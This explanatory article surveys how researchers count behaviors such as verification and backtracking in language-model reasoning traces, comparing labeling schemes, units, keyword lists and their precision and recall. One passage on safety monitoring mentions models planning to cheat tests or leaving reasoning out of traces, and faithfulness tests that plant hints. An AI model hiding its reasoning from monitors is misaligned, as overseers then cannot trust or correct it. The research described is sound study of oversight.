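# Detecting and counting cognitive behaviors in reasoning traces

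## What reasoning traces are and why researchers count behaviors in them

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before it gives its final answer. Many papers call it a chain of thought. A trace for a math problem might contain a plan, some algebra, a doubt about a step, a second calculation, and perhaps a fresh start. Since early 2025, researchers have been sorting such passages into kinds of behavior and counting them. Two of the most common kinds are verification, or checking a result already obtained, and backtracking, or abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point to try another. Researchers use the counts to describe models and to explain what training changed in them.

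Counting behaviors in traces is fairly easy. A script can search a million traces for the word "wait" in minutes, and a second language model can label every sentence for a modest fee. Interpreting the counts is harder, because a model generates a trace as it does any other text, with no guarantee that the trace records the process that produced the answer. Researchers call the degree to which it does "faithfulness".

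### From language model to reasoning model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop produces both the trace and the answer. The text the model has already written is part of the input for the next token, so the model can use an intermediate result from line three when it writes line nine. This is the usual explanation of why writing things out helps. But the network also does a lot of computation in each pass that never appears as text, and an answer can come from that computation too.

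A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a trace before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, made the type widely known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, shows how a model with a trace and a model without one answer the same riddle. The riddle describes something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. The model without a trace immediately answers "sugar cube" and then defends that answer line by line. The reasoning model goes through the clues, proposes a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settles on the coffee bean. However, one sentence in its trace treats the pencil and the candle as good fits because height and drowning have little to do with them, which is if anything a reason to reject them.

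Developers build these models in stages, and working out where a behavior came from requires knowing the order. The first stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Pretraining takes weeks or months and produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. Its training text will have included worked solutions and forum threads in which people correct themselves, so it has had many chances to learn phrases like "wait, that's wrong".

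Many developers now add mid-training, which *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes as an intermediate phase that prepares the model for the later ones. In that study, the model keeps predicting the next token during mid-training, but on a narrower range of data. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published the data and the intermediate versions for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training another 100 billion, and that the team deliberately included reasoning traces in the mid-training data. So the Olmo 3 "base model" had already been trained on traces before its training as a reasoning model began.

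Developers next fine-tune the base model on traces. They collect problems with full traces and answers, often written by a stronger reasoning model, and train the base model to imitate them. The base model learns wording as well as method, so if the stronger model writes "wait" every few lines, the fine-tuned model will probably do so too. For the Think version of Olmo 3, the team followed fine-tuning with preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and then with reinforcement learning.

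In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model is given no trace to copy. It receives a problem with a known answer and writes several attempts. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests, and assigns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook on this kind of training, writes that fine-tuning teaches form, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgment against a program.

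The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the better attempts become more probable. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report in which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented its first reasoning models. GRPO scores each attempt against the others at the same problem:

score = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

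Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

This kind of reinforcement learning scores the attempt as a whole, so it reinforces every sentence in a correct trace equally, whether the sentence helped correct an error or did nothing. It can therefore make a phrase more frequent even if the phrase didn't help, because the phrase tends to appear in attempts that succeed for other reasons.

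Zero-RL is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied it to ten base models, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) scaled it to a trillion parameters. Zero-RL is useful to researchers because a behavior that becomes common during it cannot have come from a fine-tuning set. The behavior could still have come from pretraining or mid-training data, which outsiders cannot inspect for most models. Ettinger and colleagues give this lack of access as their reason for releasing a zero-RL version of Olmo 3 with its whole training history open.

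### How the counting began

DeepSeek's January 2025 report covers two models. The company trained one of them, R1-Zero, with zero-RL. It rewarded correct final answers and a fixed format, with the reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. It deliberately gave no instruction in the prompt to reflect or to use a particular strategy. Accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The traces grew longer, and the report describes reflection and exploring alternative approaches as arising "spontaneously".

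DeepSeek's main example was a trace from an intermediate version of R1-Zero, in which the model works on an equation with nested square roots. It squares both sides, reaches a fourth-degree equation, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," before starting again from the original equation. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for both the model and the researchers, and the phrase became widely used. Counting words such as "wait" soon became a standard way to show that reflection increased over a training run.

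In the excerpt DeepSeek printed, the model's new attempt starts by squaring both sides, just as the first did, and the text stops before any answer. A reader can see that the model wrote a reconsideration, but not whether it changed the result or whether the base model would sometimes have written the same thing.

Two months later, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Stanford University, compared two small base models given the same reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved a great deal, while Llama, from Meta, soon stalled. The team proposed that four habits explain the difference: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (naming an intermediate target before working on it) and backward chaining (working from the desired result back toward the given facts).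 Qwen already showed these habits before reinforcement learning, and Llama mostly did not. To test the idea, the team trained the habits into Llama before reinforcement learning.

The proposal is based on the scoring rule, which lets reinforcement learning make a behavior more frequent only if the model already uses it in some of its successful attempts. For example, a model that never backtracks cannot be rewarded for backtracking.

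This fits poorly with the word "spontaneously". DeepSeek says training produced the behaviors, while Gandhi and colleagues argue that a model must already show them, at least occasionally, before training can do much with them. *SimpleRL-Zoo* added to the doubt by reporting that the Qwen2.5 base models, which most teams had used to reproduce DeepSeek's result, already showed self-reflection. The two accounts can both be true, since training can turn a rare behavior into a constant one. But they differ on what the training taught, and a rising count of the behaviors is consistent with either.

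Gandhi and colleagues also helped set the method by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, find the four habits in the output. A lot of later work does something similar. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), for example, has a labeling model count verification and backtracking separately, and the model's instructions also cover subgoal setting.

### Three claims behind one number

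A sentence such as "the model verifies its work more after training" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The behavior appears in the text. Some passage of the trace fits the definition of verification, or backtracking, or whatever the count is of.
2. The step affects the answer. Without that passage the model would have given a different final answer, or given the same one less reliably.
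3. Training taught the behavior. A particular stage, usually reinforcement learning, produced it, and the model did not have it before.

A careful reader with a clear definition can settle the first claim by reading the trace. The second claim is about what would have happened without the step, which the trace doesn't show. To test it, researchers cut the trace at the step, let the model continue many times with the step and without it, and compare the answers. To test the third claim, they need to compare versions of the model from before and after the training stage in question. They also need to name that stage, because in a loose sense training taught the model everything it writes.

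Take an invented trace for the product of 17 and 24:

> 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the product is 408. Let me check that. 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, which also gives 408. The answer is 408.

The words "Let me check that" introduce a real second calculation by a different method, so the trace contains verification and the first claim is true. To test the second claim, someone could cut the trace just before those words and have the model answer immediately, a hundred times. If the answer is 408 every time, and also 408 every time with the check left in, the check made no difference and the second claim is false. If the base model, before any reinforcement learning, writes "Let me check that" just as often on the same problem, the third claim is also false, at least for reinforcement learning. The count of verification steps would be 1 in all of these cases.

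Even if the check in this example doesn't change the answer, it might still have caught a mistake if the first line had ended in 418. To find out whether the check is useless or just wasn't needed here, someone has to put an error into the trace and see what the model does next.

Real traces often have roughly this shape. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for the sentences where a model proposes an answer and could plausibly stop. The traces contained about eight such proposals on average, yet around 87 percent of the time they proposed only one distinct answer. Much of the text between proposals therefore ends by confirming an answer the model had already proposed. Counting proposals cannot show how much of that text was meant to guard against mistakes and how much was habit.

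### Who uses the counts

People who train models want to know what a training run is doing before it finishes, but they can learn little from accuracy alone. Response length is a poor guide too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on traces, one model's responses to programming problems became about nineteen times longer early in training while its accuracy fell by more than half. The study tracked backtracking and verification across successive versions of the model, separately for correct and incorrect traces, to see when the extra text began to contain useful procedure. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) used a language model to sort each step of a trace into types that include all four of the Stanford habits. Trainers most want the third claim, because it tells them which data or training stage to pay for. It is also the claim where relying on a count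 alone can waste the most money. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) followed the word "wait" through the training histories of open models and concluded that it mostly arrives with the training data, before reinforcement learning starts.

Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside the network, need the labels more than the totals. A label marks a place in the text where something may be happening, so they can examine the network's internal activity there, or alter it and see whether the behavior becomes more or less common. *Latent Reward Steering* (2026) takes the second approach, intervening on a model while it runs and having GPT-4o judge whether each of five behaviors, including verification and course correction, occurs anywhere in the trace. Other researchers want to describe how models differ. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning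 by Language Models* (2025) found that models without reasoning training spend most of a response carrying out a solution, while reasoning models keep going back and forth between exploring and checking. The first claim is enough for that kind of description, but explaining how the network gets its answers requires the second.

Other people monitor traces for safety. They read them, or have another model read them, for signs that a system is about to do something its operators would not want. They care more about content, such as a stated plan to cheat on a test, than about how often the model checks its work. But they also infer the model's process from its text, and they need that inference to hold in the worst cases, when the model has a reason to leave something out. Researchers test this by planting a hint in a question and seeing whether the model acknowledges in its trace that it used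 the hint.

Some monitoring methods also use these words, treating "wait" or "hmm" as a sign that the model is unsure. Kou and colleagues tested this assumption on Olmo 3 by inserting arithmetic errors into partial solutions. After zero-RL training, the words were better at distinguishing faulty steps from sound ones, but they also appeared more readily overall, so an alarm threshold tuned before that training would no longer fit the model.

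## Defining the behaviors and the unit of counting

Two people can read the same trace and report different numbers of verification steps without either misreading it. They may define verification differently, divide the trace differently, or disagree about whether to count a second check separately. Papers usually specify these choices in an appendix, so a reader who sees only the headline figure can't tell what was counted.

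### The original definitions and a trace to try them on

Gandhi and colleagues wrote their definitions while studying Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. They gave an example phrase for each of the four habits:

- Verification, meaning systematic checks of intermediate results: "Let's verify this result by..."
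- Backtracking, meaning explicit revision after detecting an error: "This approach won't work because..."
- Subgoal setting, meaning breaking a problem into manageable steps: "To solve this, we first need to..."
- Backward chaining: "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..."

They also described how each behavior appears in text. For example, backtracking text contradicts an earlier step and replaces it, while verification text compares an outcome with the criteria for a solution. They picked these four because the behaviors depart from linear reasoning and are easy to spot, and they did not claim that the list was complete.

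One of their puzzles asks for 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. The solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Here is an invented trace that gets there:

> (1) 32 is 8 times 4, so I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3.
>
> (2) 25 + 3 = 28, and 30 − 28 = 2.
>
> (3) Wait, 2 is not 8.
>
> (4) Go back: 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8.
>
> (5) Check: 8 × 4 = 32.

All four behaviors seem to appear in this trace. Step 1 works back from 32 and sets 8 as an intermediate target. Step 2 is plain arithmetic. Step 3 compares 2 with the target of 8, step 4 drops the first combination and tries another, and step 5 announces a check. Most readers would probably accept this description, but it leaves out how many times each behavior occurred.

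### How later studies changed the labels

*SimpleRL-Zoo* kept three of the labels and replaced backward chaining with enumeration, which means working exhaustively through several cases or possibilities. The stated reason is that backward chaining was not relevant to the task, which was mathematics problems from grade school to competition level. Enumeration is a sensible label for problems that split into cases, but two papers can now each report on four cognitive behaviors and have only three in common.

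Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, expanded the original list of four to six by adding summarization, in which the model reviews finished subtasks and decides what comes next, and anticipation, in which it foresees possible errors or explores alternative solutions. They called subgoal setting and summarization "planning" and the other four "self-reflection", and concluded that planning contributes more to solving problems. The grouping is debatable, because in step 1 of the Countdown trace the model works backward to decide what to do next, which looks like planning. Backward chaining was one of the less common behaviors in the successful responses they examined, so counting it as planning would make planning look somewhat less dominant.

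*Apriel-Reasoner*, a report on a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow, added four labels to the original ones: problem setup, forward reasoning, final answer, and a category for steps that contribute nothing new. With these, every part of a trace gets a label. Most of its definitions include an exclusion rule. For example, a step does not count as subgoal setting if the model performs an intermediate calculation without stating it as a target, and a step that only simplifies an expression does not count as backward chaining.

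The exclusions matter a lot for subgoal setting, because a loose reading of "breaking a problem into manageable steps" fits almost any solution with more than one line. Under the stricter rule, subgoal setting made up 0.5 percent of the steps the team's starting model wrote on the 2025 AIME problems, and 1.4 percent after reinforcement learning.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), an interpretability paper, uses a different list. It labels every sentence in a trace to study which ones steer the final answer. Its eight categories are problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management, result consolidation, self checking and final answer emission. Self checking is close to verification. Backtracking falls under uncertainty management, which also includes expressions of confusion and re-evaluation in general. Subgoal setting fits under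 plan generation, and backward chaining probably does too.

These categories can't be converted into the Stanford habits after labeling. In the 20 traces that Bogdan and colleagues labeled, active computation made up 32.7 percent of sentences, fact retrieval 20.1 percent, plan generation 15.5 percent and uncertainty management 14.0 percent. The last figure is at best an upper limit on backtracking, because it includes expressions of doubt after which the model continues with the same approach.

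### The unit, and how many labels it can carry

The simplest unit is the whole trace. Gandhi and colleagues gave each trace to a judge, meaning a language model prompted to label or count behaviors, and asked it one question per behavior. This method doesn't require deciding where one step ends and the next begins, but it gives only totals. A researcher also needs to know where a particular check is to cut the trace there and see what happens without it.

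Bogdan and colleagues argue for using the sentence as the unit. Sentences are more coherent than single tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. But this produces many units, since their traces averaged 144 sentences each. A sentence can also be too small to interpret alone. For example, "Wait, 2 is not 8" is a check only because step 1 set 8 as the target.

*Apriel-Reasoner* uses a flexible unit between the two. A language model first divides the trace into consecutive spans that must reproduce the original text exactly. The model chooses the boundaries, and its choices can change the counts. Suppose it puts steps 3 and 4 of the Countdown trace into one span: "Wait, 2 is not 8. Go back: 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8." If each span gets one label, this one is labeled backtracking, and the check in step 3 is not counted. Backtracking also rises from one in five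 steps to one in four spans.

Researchers must also decide whether a unit can have more than one label. *Apriel-Reasoner* allows exactly one and tells the labeling model to pick the dominant behavior. The number of labels then equals the number of steps, which makes percentages easy to read, but when a step contains two behaviors, only one is counted. Allowing several labels per unit counts both, though the percentages can then add up to more than 100.

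Studies don't always make clear whether a sentence can have more than one label. The main text of *Thought Anchors* describes assigning each sentence to one category, but the instructions to the labeling model ask for "one or more labels" per sentence. Step 4 of the Countdown trace abandons an approach and also does arithmetic, so depending on the rule, it could count as uncertainty management, active computation, or both.

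### Instances, presence and shares

Once the labels are in place there are at least three things to count. Gandhi and colleagues asked their judge for the number of distinct occurrences of each behavior in a trace, then averaged over traces. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports the share of responses that contain the behavior at all. Zhang and colleagues also score presence, giving each behavior a 1 if it appears in a response and a 0 if it doesn't, however often it appears:

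contribution of a behavior = number of responses that contain it / number of responses analyzed

They applied this formula to models' correct responses after reinforcement learning, on problems the models had failed before that training. "Contribution" is too strong a word for the formula, because it describes what appears in correct responses and can't show whether a behavior helped. A behavior that appeared in every response, correct or incorrect, would score 1.

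Judging whether a behavior appears in a response is easier than counting how often it appears, because nobody has to decide whether two consecutive doubts are one event or two. But longer responses are much more likely to contain the behavior at least once. Suppose each sentence has a 5 percent chance of being a check, independently of the others, both before and after training. If training lengthens responses from 10 sentences to 40, the share with at least one check rises from about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) to about 87 percent, even though the rate of checks per sentence hasn't changed.

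Growth of this size happens in practice. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the responses of one model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 during training, and the shares of its responses that contained verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold. Length could explain part of that increase, but the case printed in the paper suggests it doesn't explain all of it, since the base model's output on those problems was sometimes barely a solution.

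Counting instances per trace has the same weakness, because a longer trace has more room for every behavior. Dividing by the number of steps fixes this, but the shares must then add up to 100 percent, so a fall in one label's share raises the combined share of the others. *Apriel-Reasoner* reports that non-productive steps fell from 21.4 to 14.2 percent after reinforcement learning, which means the combined share of the other labels rose from 78.6 to 85.8 percent. If the mix among them had stayed the same, each would have grown by about 9 percent. Backtracking would have gone from 5.6 to 6.1 percent, which is more than half of its reported rise to 6.4. Verification would have gone from 5.3 to 5.8 percent, but it reached 8.1, so most of that increase needs another explanation.

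### Announced and performed behavior

Gandhi and colleagues define backtracking as explicit revision, and in most of their example phrases the model announces what it is doing. A model can also revise or check its work without announcing it, as they noticed in their own experiment. Partway through training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it stopped commenting and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It was still rejecting wrong candidates, but a count that relies on explicit statements would show a drop in verification.

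The Countdown trace can be rewritten the same way: "25 + 3 = 28, 30 − 28 = 2. 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8. 8 × 4 = 32." The search is identical, with one failed attempt and one successful one. A strict reader would find no verification or backtracking, because the text contains no evaluation of the 2 and no statement that the approach is changing.

Counting behavior that a model does not announce requires inference, and it is easy to infer too much. *SimpleRL-Zoo* gives a solution to a geometry problem as an example of implicit verification, saying that the model recalculates intermediate results, such as a dot product, before finding the angle between two lines. But the printed solution shows the model calculating the dot product and the length of each vector only once, and then the cosine, which are the ordinary steps of the method. Under the exclusion rules in *Apriel-Reasoner*, these steps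 would count as forward reasoning, because the model is producing a result and has nothing yet to test. A definition of implicit verification that includes them would also include nearly any careful calculation.

Whether an announcement is itself the behavior depends on the label. Subgoal setting consists of naming a target, so an unannounced subgoal leaves little to count. Verification consists of making a comparison, and the words "let me check" only introduce it. A definition that requires the comparison but not the phrase includes unannounced checks and excludes checks that the model announces but never makes.

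### The same trace under three schemes

The table below applies the written rules of three studies to the Countdown trace by hand. A labeling model might decide some cases differently.

| Behavior | Occurrences in the trace (Gandhi and colleagues) | Presence in the trace (Zhang and colleagues) | One label per step (*Apriel-Reasoner*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 2 (steps 3 and 5) | 1 | 1 (step 3) |
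| Backtracking | 1 (step 4) | 1 | 1 (step 4) |
| Subgoal setting | 1 (step 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Backward chaining | 1 (step 1) | 1 | 1 (step 1) |
| Other labels | none in the scheme | 0 | 2 (steps 2 and 5) |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Verification drops from 2 to 1 in the presence column because the second check doesn't change a score that is already 1. It is also 1 in the last column, because the rule about repeated results prevents step 5 from being labeled as verification. Subgoal setting is missing from the last column because step 1 can have only one label. The first and last columns both total 5 by coincidence, since the first counts step 1 twice and step 2 not at all, while the last counts each step once. A generous judge could also add anticipation to the middle column, because the definition of anticipation includes exploring alternative solutions, as step 4 does.

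Steps 3 and 4 are a failed check followed by a change of course. *Apriel-Reasoner* counts a check as verification whether it succeeds or fails, and the pivot after a failure as backtracking. But the same instructions describe backtracking as having two parts, first acknowledging that something went wrong and then redirecting, and "Wait, 2 is not 8" could be that acknowledgment. The definition from Gandhi and colleagues likewise includes detecting an error as part of backtracking, so a judge could reasonably treat the two steps as one act of backtracking and report one verification for the trace instead of two. However, one of the examples they gave their judge supports the higher count, because it presents a sequence that "results in 1, which is not equal to 22" as verification.

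Bogdan and colleagues have a similar difficulty separating doubt from checking. In one of their traces, the model counts the 4s and 8s in the page numbers of a book. A sentence in which it proposes rechecking every step for mistakes is labeled self checking, but a later sentence, in which it wants to "check the hundreds place for 4's again", is labeled uncertainty management. Both sentences propose rechecking finished work. The later one opens with "Wait", which may be why the labeling model treated it differently.

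These schemes also don't record how far back the model goes. In step 4, the model keeps the target of 8 and changes only how it tries to reach it. If it had abandoned 8 × 4 and tried to make 32 as a sum, that would also count as one instance of backtracking, although the model would have discarded much more.

Steps that restate earlier results are harder to label. *Apriel-Reasoner* tells the labeling model to review its labels and change any step to "other" if its conclusion already appears earlier in the trace, even if the step looks like verification. Step 5 meets that condition because 8 × 4 = 32 already appears in step 1. The label "other" seems right here. A fuller check would evaluate (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 as a whole and confirm that it uses all four numbers.

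The same rule would label the second calculation in the earlier example of 17 times 24 as "other", even though it was a real check, because it re-derives a conclusion, 408, that is already in the trace. Successful checks are therefore more likely than failed ones to lose the verification label, since they repeat a conclusion the model had already reached. Some of the 21.4 percent of steps that the paper calls non-productive may have been successful checks, but the published shares can't show how many.

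Recording what each step refers to would help researchers see whether a supposed check compares an earlier result with something or only repeats it. Bogdan and colleagues record these links by having their labeling model list, for every sentence, the earlier sentences whose results it uses.

Step 1 of the Countdown trace is both a subgoal and backward chaining. The two are hard to distinguish in this game because dividing the target by one of the available numbers leaves a smaller target, so reasoning backward produces a subgoal almost automatically. They are easier to distinguish in other tasks, where either can occur alone. "First, find the area of the triangle" sets a subgoal without reasoning from the answer. A model that starts from the options of a multiple-choice question and checks which could be true is reasoning backward, but it has not set a subgoal.

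If a separate question is asked about each behavior, step 1 can count as both backward chaining and subgoal setting. *SimpleRL-Zoo* has no backward chaining label, so the step would count only as subgoal setting. When each step can have only one label, the choice is debatable. The table labels step 1 as backward chaining because the need for 8 comes from the target, but subgoal setting would also be defensible. A few such decisions hardly matter for common labels, but these labels can be rare. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, backward chaining rose from a share that rounds to zero to 1.0 percent of steps, and subgoal setting rose from 0.5 to 1.4 percent. A different way of breaking ties could change those figures substantially. The paper draws no separate conclusion from the rise in backward chaining.

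## Counting with keyword lists

A person can label a five-step trace by hand, but not a million long ones. The easiest alternative is to search the traces for markers, which are words or phrases that usually accompany a behavior. A model that writes "wait" in the middle of a calculation is often about to reconsider it, so a script that counts "wait" gives a rough measure of reconsideration. Anyone who uses the same traces and list will get the same count, but how well it measures the behavior depends mostly on the list.

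### The procedure

The researcher lists markers and writes a script that finds every form of each one. Kou and colleagues search the finished text rather than the tokens, so that "Wait,", "wait" and "Wait." all count as the same word. Terms like "re-evaluate" need a second entry without the hyphen. The script can search for whole words or for strings of letters, but either can miscount. A search for the string "but" also finds "distribute", which is common in algebra, while a search for the whole word "check" misses "checking".

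The researcher then reports occurrences per response, the share of responses with at least one occurrence, or occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Only the rate per 1,000 tokens corrects for longer responses, and even that can mislead because a model may repeat a keyword within a single reconsideration. DeepSeek's "Wait, wait. Wait." counts as three hits, for example. In the zero-RL run of Olmo 3, Kou and colleagues found that the share of "wait"s continuing a chain like this rose from about 12 to 21 percent, so part of the increase in the word came from this kind of repetition.

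Sampling settings affect the count even more. Temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, the final version of that Olmo model wrote "wait" about 12.7 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, it wrote the word 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29 percent of its responses reached the length limit, which suggests that some were stuck in loops. The base model wrote it about 5 times per 1,000 tokens at either temperature. The measured increase from the same training run was therefore about 2.5-fold or 15-fold, depending only on the sampling temperature.

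Finally, someone has to read a sample of the hits to see how many actually show the behavior, and a sample of the text without hits to see what the search missed.

### Three lists and what they counted

For *DeepSeek-R1*, three human experts each listed reflective words, and the team merged them into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during R1-Zero's training, which DeepSeek describes as a gradual increase in reflective behavior.

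But the responses were getting longer too, and DeepSeek doesn't mention dividing the count by length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave R1-Zero and its base model the same 500 math questions. Both correct and incorrect responses were about eight times as long after training. The two teams may have used different problems, so the comparison is rough. Still, if DeepSeek's figure is a count per response, the ten words may not have become more common per 1,000 tokens.

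DeepSeek also plotted "wait" separately. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent in bursts after step 8,000. Length alone can't easily explain that pattern, and DeepSeek concluded that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages. However, at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that this made both length and accuracy jump. The change may also have contributed to the bursts of "wait", which came at about the same time. Because "wait" was so rare at first, nearly all of the growth in the total count over thousands of steps must have come from the other nine words, which include "but" and "however".

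Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, a report on training a Qwen model for math and programming, sorted their phrases into three groups:

- Recheck, with phrases such as "reexamine", "rethink" and "double check"
- Hesitation: "wait", "but", "maybe" and "aha"
- Explore: "another way", "another approach", "another method", "but how" and "hold on"

They called a response an "aha response" if it contained any of these phrases. The phrases became more frequent during training, and the team took this to show that the model was developing an ability to verify its own work. The list doesn't justify that conclusion, because a response would count if it included a sentence like "The equation has two roots, but only one is positive", which doesn't check anything.

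In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for 17 terms: "wait", "try again" and various ways of saying "recheck" or "reconsider". They left out "but" and "however", and counted a response as reflective if it contained any term on the list. When they ran the search on a small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output, "wait" made up 97.2 percent of the detected instances, so the other 16 terms added little.

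The high frequency of "wait" among the hits doesn't show that it is a reliable indicator, although Zhu and colleagues say it does and present the result as a validation of the method. The figure would still have been 97.2 percent if half of the "wait"s had introduced nothing.

### Precision and recall

Two standard measures describe how well a search works:

precision = hits that are real / all hits

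recall = real instances that the search finds / all real instances

Low precision means many false hits, and low recall means many misses. Measuring either one requires a reference, a set of labels that the researcher accepts as correct.

In the Countdown trace from the previous section, DeepSeek's list produces two hits, "Wait" in step 3 and "Check" in step 5. Under the definitions of Gandhi and colleagues, steps 3 and 5 are verification and step 4 is backtracking. Both hits are correct, so precision is 2/2. The search misses step 4, where the model writes "Go back", so recall is 2/3. Under the stricter rules of *Apriel-Reasoner*, step 5 doesn't count as verification because it only repeats an earlier result, so precision and recall both fall to 1/2.

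| List | Steps with a hit | Precision and recall (Gandhi and colleagues' definitions) | Precision and recall (*Apriel-Reasoner*'s rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 3 and 5 | 2/2 and 2/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| *SRPO* | 3 | 1/1 and 1/3 | 1/1 and 1/2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 3 | 1/1 and 1/3 | 1/1 and 1/2 |
| Liu and colleagues | none | undefined and 0/3 | undefined and 0/2 |

The trace is too short to rank the lists, and it makes DeepSeek's look more precise than it is because it happens to contain no ordinary "but". Suppose the model had also written, "25 and 30 are large, but 3 and 4 are small. However, I can use each number only once." Both sentences contain a word from the list, but the model isn't reconsidering anything in either, so precision under the looser definitions would drop from 2/2 to 2/4. "Evaluate" can also produce false matches in mathematics, where a model may evaluate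 an expression at x = 2 without doubting anything.

The silent version of the trace, which has the same arithmetic but no commentary, matches nothing on any of the lists. If its failed attempt and change of course count as behaviors, the lists have zero recall on this trace.

Even a correct hit doesn't show which behavior is present. "Wait" introduces a check in step 3, but it could introduce a change of approach in another trace. Keyword counts therefore usually combine verification and backtracking into one figure for "reflection." These lists have no keywords for subgoal setting or backward chaining.

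A researcher can estimate precision and recall for a real collection of traces by reading samples. Suppose a keyword list flags 500 of 10,000 sentences. A reader looks at 100 of the flagged sentences and finds 70 real checks, so precision is about 70 percent and the flagged sentences contain about 350 checks. The reader then looks at 200 of the 9,500 other sentences and finds 6 checks, or 3 percent, which implies about 285 more. Recall is 350 / (350 + 285), or about 55 percent, and the traces contain roughly 635 checks rather than the 500 that the list flagged. Because the recall estimate depends on only six checks found in the second sample, the true recall could be below 40 percent or above 70. Estimating recall usually takes much more reading than estimating precision, because checks are rare in unflagged text.

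The researcher also has to repeat the exercise for every model in a comparison. If training leads a model to announce checks that it used to make silently, recall might rise from 40 to 80 percent. The keyword count would then double even though the number of checks stayed the same.

### Adding a language model to the search

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce both kinds of error. They were looking for self-reflection in base models, whose output often wanders off topic, and found that "wait" and "try again" frequently produced false hits. They dropped both and kept 15 terms with few other uses, such as "recheck", "reconsider", "double-check" and "go over the steps". They also had GPT-4o-mini sort each response into three categories: off-topic or incoherent, an attempt without self-reflection, or an attempt with it. Its instructions allowed for implicit self-reflection, such as questioning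 an assumption without using any of the listed words.

The paper gives one example of a mistake by each method. The keyword search flagged a response containing "If not, increase k and check again", which describes how a search through values of k will proceed and doesn't re-examine anything. GPT-4o-mini flagged a response to a question about the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. The response considers 496, notes that it isn't a multiple of 3, and moves on to 492. Liu and colleagues say that this is not self-reflection, but that depends partly on the definition. Gandhi and colleagues would probably call it verification, since the model compares a candidate with a condition, much as it does in "Wait, 2 is not 8".

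Liu and colleagues then combined the methods and used each to filter out the other's false positives, which implies that a response counted only if both flagged it. This should improve precision, but recall can't be higher than that of the keyword search alone. Implicit checks that only GPT-4o-mini detects are lost, although finding them was one of the reasons for using it. The two methods also aren't independent, because GPT-4o-mini's instructions contain the whole keyword list as examples of self-reflection.

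The short list misses all three passages that Liu and colleagues print from the responses of R1-Zero's base model to illustrate that it already reflects. One passage includes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and another includes "We should verify the problem conditions again", but none contains a term from the list.

In the comparison of the two methods and their combination, a question counted as showing self-reflection if at least one of its eight responses did. This makes a rare behavior look more common, as does scoring only whether a behavior appears in a long response.

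### When keywords and labels disagree

*SimpleRL-Zoo* compared keyword counting with GPT-4o labeling on a single DeepSeek-Math-7B training run. Its keywords included "recheck", "rethink", "try again", "wait", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". The share of responses containing them stayed low and almost flat, while the behaviors that GPT-4o labeled became much more common. The team read labeled responses by hand and concluded that many showed a behavior without using any of the keywords.

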